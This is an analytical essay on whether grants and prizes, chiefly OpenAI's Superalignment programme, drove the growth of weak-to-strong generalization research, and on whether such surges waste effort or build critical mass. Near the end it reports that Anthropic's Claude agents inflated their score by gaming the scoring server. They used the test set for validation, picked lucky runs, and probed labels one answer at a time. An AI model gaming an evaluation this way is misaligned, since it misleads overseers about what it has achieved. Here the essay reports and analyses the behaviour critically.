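Other funders paid for some of the surge, including two follow-ups from outside the grant program. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) acknowledges the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a Beijing city program for young scientists. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges the same foundation, a Beijing research academy, Singapore's education ministry and a university fellowship. Neither acknowledges OpenAI, as work funded by the grants should. Lang and his co-authors work for Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, which presumably paid their salaries.

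Two acknowledgements are far too few to estimate what share of the follow-ups OpenAI funded. Even if it had funded half of them, there would be a one-in-four chance that two picked at random had no OpenAI funding, and these two were not picked at random. But they show that the topic attracted researchers with public money from other countries, who worked on it without OpenAI's funding.

Someone could get a better estimate in an afternoon by reading the acknowledgements of all 30 papers in Yao and colleagues' survey. They could also take a list of grant winners and look for the results that OpenAI expected each of them to publish. The program could still have influenced papers that don't mention OpenAI, because rejected applicants had no grant to acknowledge.

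Many applicants may have been rejected. If the average award was $200,000, like Meng's, there were about 50 awards. The University of Oxford reported an acceptance rate of under 2%, which would mean more than 2,500 applications. If only one in ten was about weak-to-strong generalization, 250 people or teams had written a plan for such a project by February 2024. A small share of them could have produced all 30 papers by continuing without a grant. These estimates rely on one winner's award and another winner's acceptance rate, but they are reason enough not to dismiss the program just because its money went elsewhere.

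### The paper, the code and the grants

The timing does not show whether the paper or the grants prompted the research that followed. OpenAI submitted the paper to a preprint server late on 14 December 2023, and OpenAI's Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote it, announced the grants the same day. The OpenAI post that presented the results said the code and the grants were both meant to "kickstart more research in this area".

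*Super(ficial)-alignment* first appeared in June 2024, about three months after the first grant winners could have expected an answer. A project that started with grant money is unlikely to have been ready by then, but the code had already been available for six months.

On 26 February 2024, eight days after the grant deadline, OpenAI posted a talk by Burns and a co-author, Pavel Izmailov, on its public forum. The page has had about 20,500 views. Viewers who took up the topic because of the talk couldn't have been hoping for a grant from that round, though some may have hoped for another.

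The number of papers kept rising after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. The fellowships were initially for one year, so most of that money should have been spent by mid-2025. Some papers from late 2025 may have been grant projects that took a while to publish. But the grants are unlikely to explain papers from the second half of 2026, particularly as the funder had by then given researchers good reason to doubt that more money was coming.

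The other topics in the call allow a further test. Scalable oversight and interpretability were in the same program, with the same award sizes and prestige, but OpenAI did not release a new experiment, code and a score for either of them that day. If weak-to-strong generalization grew much faster than the other two, relative to how active each already was, the paper and its code would be the more likely cause. If all three sped up together, the grants would look more important. Silva's subject totals combine all six years, so they can't settle this, but the underlying data must include yearly counts. The test would still be imperfect, because more grants may have gone to one topic than to another.

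### A cheap experiment with a single score

The main explanation other than the grants is that OpenAI had found a problem that was unusually easy to work on. Its paper lists the method's advantages almost like an advertisement. Researchers can choose any task and any pair of models, so they don't need expensive ones, and they get results quickly because they don't need human participants.

Lang and colleagues show that a follow-up study can require few resources. They used OpenAI's code with its default settings and at most 20,000 examples from each of three public question datasets. They used smaller models to supervise a freely available student model with 14 billion parameters, and ran everything on one machine with eight GPUs. Many university labs already have access to similar hardware and would not need even the smallest of OpenAI's grants to do such a study.

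PGR also gave researchers a simple way to show progress. On a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on weak labels:

| | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8% | 0 |
| Student, ordinary training | 88.1% | 0.45 |
| Student, Lang and colleagues' method | 90.6% | 0.71 |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 1 |

Their method raised accuracy by 2.5 points and PGR by 0.26. The PGR gain looks much more impressive because the supervisor and ceiling were less than ten points apart. This isn't dishonest, since PGR is meant to measure progress across the gap, but it means a small improvement in accuracy can produce a large one in PGR. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of up to 100% on some models for maths problems, which could give the impression that the problem has been solved.

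Scores on other tasks were worse. In Lang and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 as supervisor, OpenAI's confidence method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the student did worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.11. This variation leaves plenty of room for further papers to improve the results.

Theorists found the setting convenient too. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls OpenAI's finding "somewhat surprising" and sets out a mathematical framework for it. The idea is that a student can improve on its supervisor by failing to fit the weak labels. In a simple version, the student can represent only certain functions, including the correct one, and if it can represent two functions it can also represent any average of them. Training picks whichever of these functions is closest to the weak labels. If we measure error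 by average squared distance, geometry then guarantees that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the distance between the student's answers and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student flexible enough to copy every label has no misfit, and the guarantee then promises no improvement.

Once someone has proved a result like this, others can change an assumption and prove a new one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites at least four theory papers on weak-to-strong generalization from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2025. One of them extends the misfit result to other measures of error. Yao and colleagues analysed the effect of a model's earlier training. They proved that, for a hard enough concept in their simplified setting, a large model starting from random values learns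 almost nothing even from correct labels, whereas one that starts close enough to the answer can outperform its weak supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives exact conditions for an even simpler kind of network, in which training adjusts only the last layer.

Yao and colleagues discuss 30 follow-ups and cite 16 of them for theoretical results. A theory paper tends to cite more theory, so the share among all follow-ups is probably lower. But these 16 papers weaken the case that the grants caused the surge, because half of each fellowship was for computing and research costs, and proving a theorem takes little computing.

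This resembles the package of theory and standard techniques that Fujimura found in cancer research. OpenAI's code served the same purpose as the laboratory manuals and mail-order enzymes, and the problem was "doable" in her sense. Researchers also mostly stayed close to what the code provided. Ye pointed out in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* that existing work used simple classification tasks instead of practical alignment problems. We would expect this if researchers came for an experiment that was ready to run, whereas I think those who cared about supervising superhuman systems would have moved on to harder tasks sooner.

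Low cost can't fully explain the follow-ups, since most cheap experiments attract no other researchers. Researchers noticed this one partly because it came from OpenAI and used GPT-4 at a time when few outsiders could train that model. The grants may have strengthened the impression that the topic mattered, but OpenAI's paper and code would have created much of that impression without them. On the present evidence, the paper and code would most likely have led to most of the follow-ups on their own, and the grants probably brought in some additional researchers.

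### Many papers, few safety researchers

Someone looking only at the technical safety field might not have noticed a surge. The *Shallow review* estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time people worked on weak-to-strong generalization in 2025. It lists only four outputs, compared with the 20 papers from that year in Yao and colleagues' survey.

The two sources are more consistent than they seem. If each of the 20 papers took half a year of one person's time, they would equal a year's work by ten full-time researchers, which is in the middle of the *Shallow review*'s range. Machine-learning researchers often work on several projects at once, so a topic can produce many papers while hardly anyone works on it full-time. Of the four listed outputs, one is by Lang, Huang and Li and another is by a team that includes Yao, so the reviewers were drawing on the same literature but selected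 much less of it.

They may also have left some papers out for not being about safety. Several from 2026 use a weak model mainly to make a strong one more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model that is good at maths helps train a larger one. The larger model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions rises from 38.9 to 56.5, above the small model's 51.8. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses the changes that training made to a weak model to guide the training of a strong one, and *Allspark* (2026) uses a weak model to guide strong ones whose settings stay fixed. Other papers are closer to the original problem. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, is about deciding which of a weak supervisor's labels to believe.

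A funder who counted every paper with "weak-to-strong" in the title would get a large number, and some of those papers would be general machine learning work that has kept the term. The alignment work might still be growing, but the count alone wouldn't show it.

The number of machine-learning papers on weak-to-strong generalization rose quickly, but there is only indirect evidence of a bandwagon, in which people join partly because others are joining. Lang and colleagues compared their method with at least three alternatives from other follow-ups, so earlier papers gave later ones methods to improve on. The theorists likewise extended one another's results. An overview from a year after the original paper, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), called OpenAI's study "very preliminary" and said there was much left to explore, inviting others to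 join. But nobody has asked these researchers for their reasons, as Fujimura did with the researchers she studied. Some may have joined because the topic was popular, and others would have taken up such an easy problem even if no one else had.

Weak-to-strong generalization was probably a bandwagon in machine learning, judging by the number of papers, though it grew no faster than the safety research around it. The count of people working full-time on technical safety shows no sign of a bandwagon, but its range of 2 to 20 is too small and too vague to show a rise, and neither count measures whether the papers were worth writing.

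## What followed other alignment calls and prizes

Weak-to-strong generalization stands out because many papers followed it, so, like Fujimura's oncogenes, it is a poor guide to how often surges happen. OpenAI's Superalignment call also covered at least six other research directions. Suppose the grants had no effect, and each of the seven had an independent 15% chance of taking off within two years for other reasons. There would still be about a 68% chance that at least one took off, and people would write about whichever did.

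A fairer test would include programs that announced a target, regardless of what followed. Three Open Philanthropy calls, two contests and a British-led fund announced targets between 2021 and 2025.

The six cases are not independent. Open Philanthropy also paid for one of the contests, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Samuel Bowman of New York University (NYU) received a grant from the 2021 call and then helped run that contest, and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received money from both the 2021 call and the British-led fund. Nobody seems to have counted the papers on each target before and after each program, so a large surge could be detected from this evidence but a small one could not.

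### Topics that other forces were already pushing

In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. It reports awarding $15.7 million and names 23 recipients. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on better use of human feedback, five on interpretability, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on another topic. If the list is complete, the average award was about $680,000.

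Safety research did grow afterwards. If each recipient had published two of the 160 safety papers that Silva counted for 2023, the program would have accounted for more than a quarter of them. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies had strong commercial reasons to study human feedback. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the 2026 announcement of a new alignment nonprofit, calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "today's primary alignment technique". Research on it clearly surged, but probably would have surged even without seven academic grants.

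The two awards for measuring risks seem to have gone to work that fewer others were doing. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy complained that almost no benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) tracked progress toward the extreme capabilities it worried about. It launched a separate call for benchmarks of language-model agents, which act on their own by, for instance, using a web browser or running code. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours.

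Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. At those sizes, the money would pay for 8 to 83 projects. Each had to produce a benchmark, so the number of agent benchmarks had to rise unless most of the projects failed.

Interest in agent benchmarks was already rising before Open Philanthropy's call, which cited Mind2Web, WebArena, GAIA and MLAgentBench, all from 2023, as examples of eligible work. Companies developing agents also needed ways to compare them. Open Philanthropy had even considered whether its benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, which would be a concern only if developers found them useful. Agent benchmarks became much more common over the next two years. I think this would have happened without the call, though perhaps with fewer of the long, realistic tasks that Open Philanthropy wanted.

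Open Philanthropy released a sister call at about the same time, on forecasting the effects of language models. *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting* describes it as much broader and less detailed. The two calls had the same funder and similar timing, so comparing them could show whether a detailed call draws more new work than a broad one.

### Contests that attracted entries but no visible surge

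The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly even when people can't check its answers. Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for a case in which each one would fail.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people had submitted 30 proposals by mid-January, and that eight of those people shared $70,000. By the time the contest closed a month later, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. The early awards may have encouraged others to enter, but many people also submit just before a deadline.

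There is no sign that a comparable number of papers on eliciting latent knowledge followed. ARC turned to a narrower mathematical problem, formalizing the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach. A search for the contest's term could therefore miss some of ARC's later work on eliciting latent knowledge.

Whether ARC's topic surged depends on whether it includes the follow-ups to OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI explains this generalization as training that brings out knowledge the strong model already has, which is close to what ARC wanted. If the follow-ups count, the topic did surge, but nearly two years after the contest and with an obvious cause of its own. The theoretical side of the problem seems to have stayed small. *Resolution* describes the field in 2026 as having no large organisations focused on alignment theory, although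 its founders were starting one and so had an interest in saying this.

The Inverse Scaling Prize's target was much easier to test. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* asked for important tasks on which they do worse. It offered a $100,000 grand prize and another $150,000 in smaller prizes.

The first round attracted 43 submissions and produced four winners, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper that came out of the contest, reports a total of 99 submissions by the end of the second round in October 2022. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* lists over 80 unique submissions, so some entrants had probably revised a task and entered it again. The organizers awarded 11 Third Prizes worth $5,000 each, using about $55,000 of the $250,000. They awarded no grand prize because they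 hadn't found a robust, major problem that seemed likely to matter in the long term.

Some of the winning tasks soon looked less worrying. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model reversed the trend on one of them. The organizers had disputed an earlier claim of this kind, partly because the models in that case had seen an example of how to do the task. Even so, a student choosing a topic in 2023 could reasonably have feared that the next model would make her result obsolete. The prize produced a paper and a set of tasks, but no obvious surge of research followed.

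An older contest lost most of its entrants while it was still running. The AI Alignment Prize invited work on alignment in general, so it had no neglected topic as its target and doesn't belong among the six. The figures come from *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*:

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

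The last round paid twice as much as the third but drew fewer entries, though entrants may not have known how much the organizers would pay. The organizers thought a lack of prestige and the time needed to run the prize had held it back. The winning entries were polished, which may also have discouraged beginners.

Although the contest shrank, safety papers increased about a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, by the count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. A program can lose three-quarters of its entrants shortly before its field grows rapidly, so funders can't reliably judge how much work people are doing on a topic by the number of applications.

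### Programs too recent to judge

Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call for technical safety research as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It asked for only 300 words at first, so people could apply without committing to much. The call closed in April 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept the form open until July for applicants it had asked to revise their ideas and for late applicants who could meet a high bar (*Request for Proposals*, 2025).

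The two years after the April deadline end in April 2027, so it is too early to say what followed. But the call will allow an unusually good comparison, because Open Philanthropy starred 8 of its 21 research areas as favorites, discouraged 3 with a dagger and left 10 unmarked. If its preferences influenced researchers, work on the starred areas should grow fastest and work on the discouraged areas slowest.

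Even that result would not settle the question, because Open Philanthropy may have starred areas that were about to grow anyway, just as a prize committee might. Someone should still decide now which papers belong to each area, because anyone who decides in 2027 may define the areas to fit whichever topics have become popular.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund whose other backers include companies, charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The total averages about £450,000 per project.

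The fund covers a very broad range of problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two challenges of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and designing systems that don't attempt them. It then divides these into questions for particular disciplines, such as economics or learning theory. With 60 projects spread this widely, the funding is unlikely to crowd any one topic. AISI described some questions in more detail than others, but warned applicants not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance, since it mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on. Applicants may have done so anyway, which would be an unintended signal effect.

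UK AISI's *How to apply* set a six-week application window, from 30 July to 10 September. That is long enough to describe an existing project in terms of AI alignment, but not much time for a mathematician to develop a new one. One award went to Eva Silverstein and Ganguli to test a neural network training method that Silverstein had already helped develop. The project goes beyond relabelling, since it includes new experiments on whether the method makes AI systems easier to steer. But it shows how a researcher can enter alignment without leaving her own subject.

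The 41 shortlisted applicants who didn't win are the best comparison group for the 60 who did. AISI's staff had helped all 101 improve their plans and budgets. If most of the 41 do their projects anyway, the grants will have added less research than they funded. Like other comparisons of winners and losers, this one wouldn't measure the effect of the announcement itself.

AISI did not hold the second round it had planned. When the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised another round that summer. By mid-August, the government said on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

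The notice gave no reason. Several members of the AISI team that ran the fund, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left to found Resolution, the new nonprofit. This is a guess, but their departure may have made a second round harder to run.

Resolution will also make the Alignment Project's effect harder to measure. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's whole fund, though $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to give a small part of the money to researchers elsewhere. If alignment theory has grown by February 2028, two years after the Alignment Project's first awards, this grant will be at least as plausible an explanation as the Alignment Project.

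### The programs compared

| Program and target | Money | Applications and awards | Work on the target in the next two years | What else could explain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021: alignment of deep learning systems | $15.7 million | Applications not given; 23 named recipients | Grew overall; human feedback surged, but risk measurement apparently didn't | ChatGPT, and companies' use of human feedback |
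| ARC contest, 2022: eliciting latent knowledge | $274,000 | 197 proposals; 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions | No visible surge under that name | OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and code, if the follow-ups count |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022: tasks on which larger models do worse | $250,000 offered, about $55,000 paid | 99 submissions; 11 prizes | No visible surge | Wider interest in testing language models |
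| Open Philanthropy, 2023: benchmarks for agents | $25 million | Applications not given; 8 to 83 awards, judging by grant size | Grew a lot | Better agents, and companies' need to compare them |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025: 21 areas of technical safety | About $40 million planned | Not given | Too early | Other new funders, and general growth in safety research |
| Alignment Project, 2025: two broad alignment challenges | £27 million | More than 800 applications; 60 awards | Too early | Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution |

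Four of the six programs are old enough to judge, and work grew strongly on two of their targets. If these four were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%. The table therefore can't show how often a program's topic surges, let alone how often the program causes the surge. It does show that a funder can announce a target, attract many applicants and still see no obvious surge.

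### What the quiet topics had in common

Eliciting latent knowledge and inverse scaling received very little money. Their two contests together paid about $330,000, less than half the average award in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. The contests also paid for finished entries, so winners got a few thousand dollars but no position in which to continue the work. Risk measurement, the other topic that little research followed, received only two awards in 2021.

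Most of the research on weak-to-strong generalization probably depended more on OpenAI's code and score than on its grants, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. ARC's contest offered neither. Entrants wrote arguments, ARC often found counterexamples, and a beginner would have struggled to turn the exchange into a conference paper.

The Inverse Scaling Prize is harder to explain this way, because its problems were "doable" by Fujimura's standard. Entrants could measure their results, and the experiments were fairly cheap. But finding one task on which larger models did worse didn't give the next researcher a score to beat. That researcher had to find another task, and a larger model might then solve both. When better models could pass the old agent benchmarks, by contrast, researchers had a reason to write harder ones.

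Companies also had an immediate use for human feedback and agent benchmarks, and much less use for a list of odd tasks or a theoretical proposal. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of commercial demand from the effects of grant size and how easily one paper leads to another. A funder could test that last effect cheaply by running two contests with equal prizes on similar topics and releasing code and a common score for only one.

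## Whether a surge is waste or critical mass

A funder can't judge whether a program did any good by counting follow-up papers. The 30 follow-ups that Yao and colleagues discuss might be the work of 30 teams repeating each other, or a topic might need that many to have enough people to check results, review papers and maintain shared code.

### The case for waste

A surge can waste effort even if every paper in it is correct. Suppose 40 researchers each spend half a year on a new method for the same test, and nobody ever uses 35 of the methods again. Those 35 took 17.5 person-years, about 3% of a year's work by the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety. If the researchers came from other alignment problems, those problems lost that work.

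Each of the 40 may have chosen sensibly. A variant of a known method takes little time, reviewers know how to judge it, and a small gain on a familiar score can be enough to publish. A new question takes longer and may lead nowhere.

Similar papers also use up readers' attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a field can publish so much that its readers stop taking in new ideas. They suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, which pushes authors to stay close to those. They also suggest that if new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete with each other before any can spread through the field.

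Chu and Evans tested this on about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, their largest subject, citations became more concentrated as the number of papers grew:

| Papers published in the year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
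| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Slightly above 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans correlated the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. A paper that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in the smaller field and less than a year in the larger one, which suggests that a paper in a large field will never become famous if it doesn't do so quickly.

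They also measured whether a paper displaces earlier work. A paper scores above zero if more later papers cite it alone than cite it together with the work it built on. About 49% of papers score above zero in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in one with 10,000 and 13% in one with 100,000. A paper with a long reference list is more likely to share a reference with the papers that cite it, which lowers its score, so some of this fall could be an artifact of the measure if papers in large fields have longer lists.

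Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes. The most obvious is age, because older fields tend to be larger and more settled. They report in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing, after allowing for the calendar year and differences between subjects. Growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would then add 0.18, well under half of the 0.49 difference between small and large fields. Size still seems to matter, but less than the simple comparison suggests.

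None of this shows that 30 follow-ups can clog a small topic. Safety research as a whole only passed 1,000 papers a year in 2025, by Silva's count of ten conferences, and even that is at the low end of the comparison. Chu and Evans also warn that progress may happen in specialties smaller than the subjects they studied. Their findings could even support a steering program, because a researcher who leaves a huge field for a neglected problem leaves readers who may overlook a new idea for a topic where almost everyone will see it. She will still need the attention of conference reviewers, who also have to read papers from the rest of machine learning.

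### The case for critical mass

When very few people work on a topic, they can't do some of the ordinary work of science. Suppose there are eight of them, in two groups of four. When one group submits a paper, the only qualified reviewers are the four people in the competing group. If someone spends a year writing shared code that saves each user two months, it takes six users to recover that year. And nobody will repeat someone else's experiment if all eight are busy with their own.

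On this view, the 35 unused methods may not have been wasted. A near-duplicate paper is an unplanned replication, and a failed method can save the next person from trying it. But researchers get these benefits only if they compare their results and report the failures. If each of the 35 papers reported a small success on a different dataset, they would give readers little help in choosing between the methods.

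Evidence on how fields form comes mainly from a group of physicists and historians of science. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) treats ideas as slow infections. Its model sorts researchers into those who might take up an idea, those learning it, those publishing on it and those who have stopped. The group fitted the model to six fields and estimated that learning took between 1.4 and 5 years.

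They also found a simple relationship between a field's new authors and its new papers in each year:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

Here C is a constant. If α is 1, doubling the number of new authors doubles the number of papers. Quantum computing had an α of about 1 until the mid-1990s. Then researchers found algorithms that would make a quantum computer much faster than an ordinary one at certain tasks, and α rose to 1.37, so doubling the new authors multiplied the number of papers by about 2.6. For research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, α was 0.78, so doubling the new authors multiplied the number of papers by only 1.7.

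Bettencourt and colleagues read an α above 1 as a sign of vitality and one below 1 as typical of a dying subject. That seems too strong. The formula compares all new papers with new authors only, so a field that keeps its older authors will look more productive even if nobody writes faster. Research on H5N1 bird flu had an α of 0.87, yet it was growing quickly and showed no sign of levelling off. The formula also doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

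Co-authorship networks show more clearly whether people are building on a common base. In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) mapped who had published together in each of eight fields. Young fields had small, separate clusters of co-authors. As successful fields matured, the clusters joined into a single network that included most of the authors. In cold fusion, the discredited claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature, the clusters never joined, even though 1,637 authors published 871 papers. In the journal version, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) write that "pathological" fields seemingly never make this transition, but cold fusion was the only such field they studied.

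Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, estimated how many authors nine fields had when their main networks formed:

| Field | Authors |
|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu | 18 |
| Prions and scrapie | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 |
| String theory | 915 |
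| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

The largest number is about 350 times the smallest, so a funder can't take a target from this table. The numbers also depend on where someone draws the boundary of a field. Carbon nanotube research is part of nanotechnology, and its network formed with about a tenth as many authors.

Adding people probably doesn't connect the clusters by itself. Bettencourt and Kaiser think shared concepts and techniques connect them, which fits what Fujimura found in cancer genetics. Quantum computing gained some authors for years without becoming more closely connected, because it had no common framework. Bettencourt and Kaiser also say the transition is necessary for a breakthrough but probably not sufficient, since large mixed collections of patents and preprints show it too.

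### How large a group has to be

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to quantify critical mass. They used a 2008 British government assessment that graded university groups' research, and gave the top grade the most weight. In most subjects, quality per person rose with group size up to a certain size, then flattened or rose more slowly. Kenna and Berche attribute the change to a limit on how many colleagues a person can work with closely.

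They define critical mass as half the group size at which the change happens. Suppose quality per person is 10 + 2N in a group of N people, up to 12 people, and stays at 34 in larger groups. A new member then adds 34 units to the total quality of any group that already has at least 12 people. The same person would add 28 units to a group of four (raising its total from 72 to 100) and 44 to a group of eight (from 208 to 252). Critical mass is six, roughly the size at which a new member starts to add more to a small group than to a large one.

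This is a much milder idea than the threshold in the earlier model, where five people produced nothing. In this example, four people already do useful work.

Kenna and Berche estimate a critical mass of two or fewer in pure mathematics, about 6 in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences. For computer science, estimates of about 6, 16 and 25 fitted almost equally well. They suggest that computer science is made up of several subjects with different working habits. Alignment is probably a similar mixture, since a proof in agent foundations takes fewer people than a large experiment on language models.

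The grades may partly reflect reputation, because large departments tend to be better known. Kenna and Berche argue that group size mostly drives quality, rather than the reverse, but their data can't rule out favourable treatment by assessors. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same theory, reports that multiple citation-based analyses found no evidence of critical mass in the usual sense of a threshold for acceptable quality.

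The theory also applies to the researchers in one department, not to everyone working on a topic. A hundred researchers could take up scalable oversight without any university having more than two of them. If Kenna and Berche are right, a funder would often do better to give several awards to one promising group than to spread single fellowships across many universities.

### What the weak-to-strong follow-ups established

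Weak-to-strong generalization had several of the benefits of critical mass from the start. OpenAI's paper came with shared code and a common score, so researchers didn't have to wait for a larger community to build them. Nobody seems to have mapped the topic's co-authors. If the 30 follow-ups had four authors each and no overlap, 120 people would have written them, which is about the number at which the co-author network for cosmological inflation formed. This comparison is too loose to show that weak-to-strong generalization has become a field.

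A surge is better judged by what researchers learned from it. Yao and colleagues' proof and the misfit theorem suggest that a student model can beat its teacher if it starts with a good deal of knowledge about the task and doesn't copy all the teacher's mistakes. In practice, Lang and colleagues improved results by choosing when to use the weak labels.

Scores in Lang and colleagues' tests were uneven across tasks, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next. The theory covers much simpler networks than the language models people want to supervise, so researchers can't yet use it to predict which tasks will go badly.

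Most objections concern the difference between a small model and a human. OpenAI had already acknowledged some of these differences in its paper, and Ye had complained about the simple tasks. *Super(ficial)-alignment* raised the more worrying possibility that a strong model may behave well in areas its weak supervisor understands and badly elsewhere. An average score on questions with known answers could easily miss that.

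The score also couldn't be calculated in the situation that motivates the research. PGR is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers, and calculating it requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. People supervising a superhuman system on questions beyond their ability wouldn't have those answers, so they would have to trust a method because it had worked on easier questions.

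So the follow-ups did more to explain an effect than to solve the problem of supervision. By early 2026, they were much more useful to a funder who wanted to understand when weak labels are enough than to one who wanted a method for training the next generation of models.

### Anthropic's nine agents

Anthropic then tested whether AI agents could improve on the existing methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

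Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started in a different direction, which sped up progress.

The comparison favoured the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones.

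The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. This let them use the test set as a validation set, choosing between methods by their test scores. Some trained the same method repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the model that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

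Choosing the luckiest run probably can't explain the whole improvement. If luck typically moved the score by 0.05 in either direction, the best of 100 runs would be only about 0.13 above the average. But the agents could also build each new attempt on the last lucky one, so 0.97 is a generous estimate of how well the method would do on fresh data.

Results on new tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematical answers and 47% on checking code. The other method recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate on code. This is further evidence that a student needs to know the task well before a weak teacher can help it. The researchers also adjusted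 each method's settings for the new tasks, so the tasks were not fully held out.

Finally, they tried a method in the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, this method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show what the 0.97 method would do in production. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, though, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim. Wen and colleagues also tried only one simple way of reading the large model's preferences, and suspect that a better one might have helped.

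### Two readings of the same experiment

Someone who thinks the surge was wasteful can point out that, more than two years after OpenAI's paper, two capable researchers recovered only 0.23 of the gap with four methods from earlier work. The agents did far better, and they cost less than a fifth of the smallest Superalignment grant. If a few days of automated search can replace so much human work, the funder might have done better to send those researchers to a problem that a machine couldn't search.

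But four methods are a small sample of a literature with at least 30 follow-ups, and one of the four, simply training on the weak labels, is the baseline that follow-ups try to improve on. Wen and colleagues also made their tests difficult on purpose and used much smaller models than GPT-4. A low score on those tests doesn't show that the same methods would fail elsewhere, just as the agents' high score didn't show that their methods would succeed in production.

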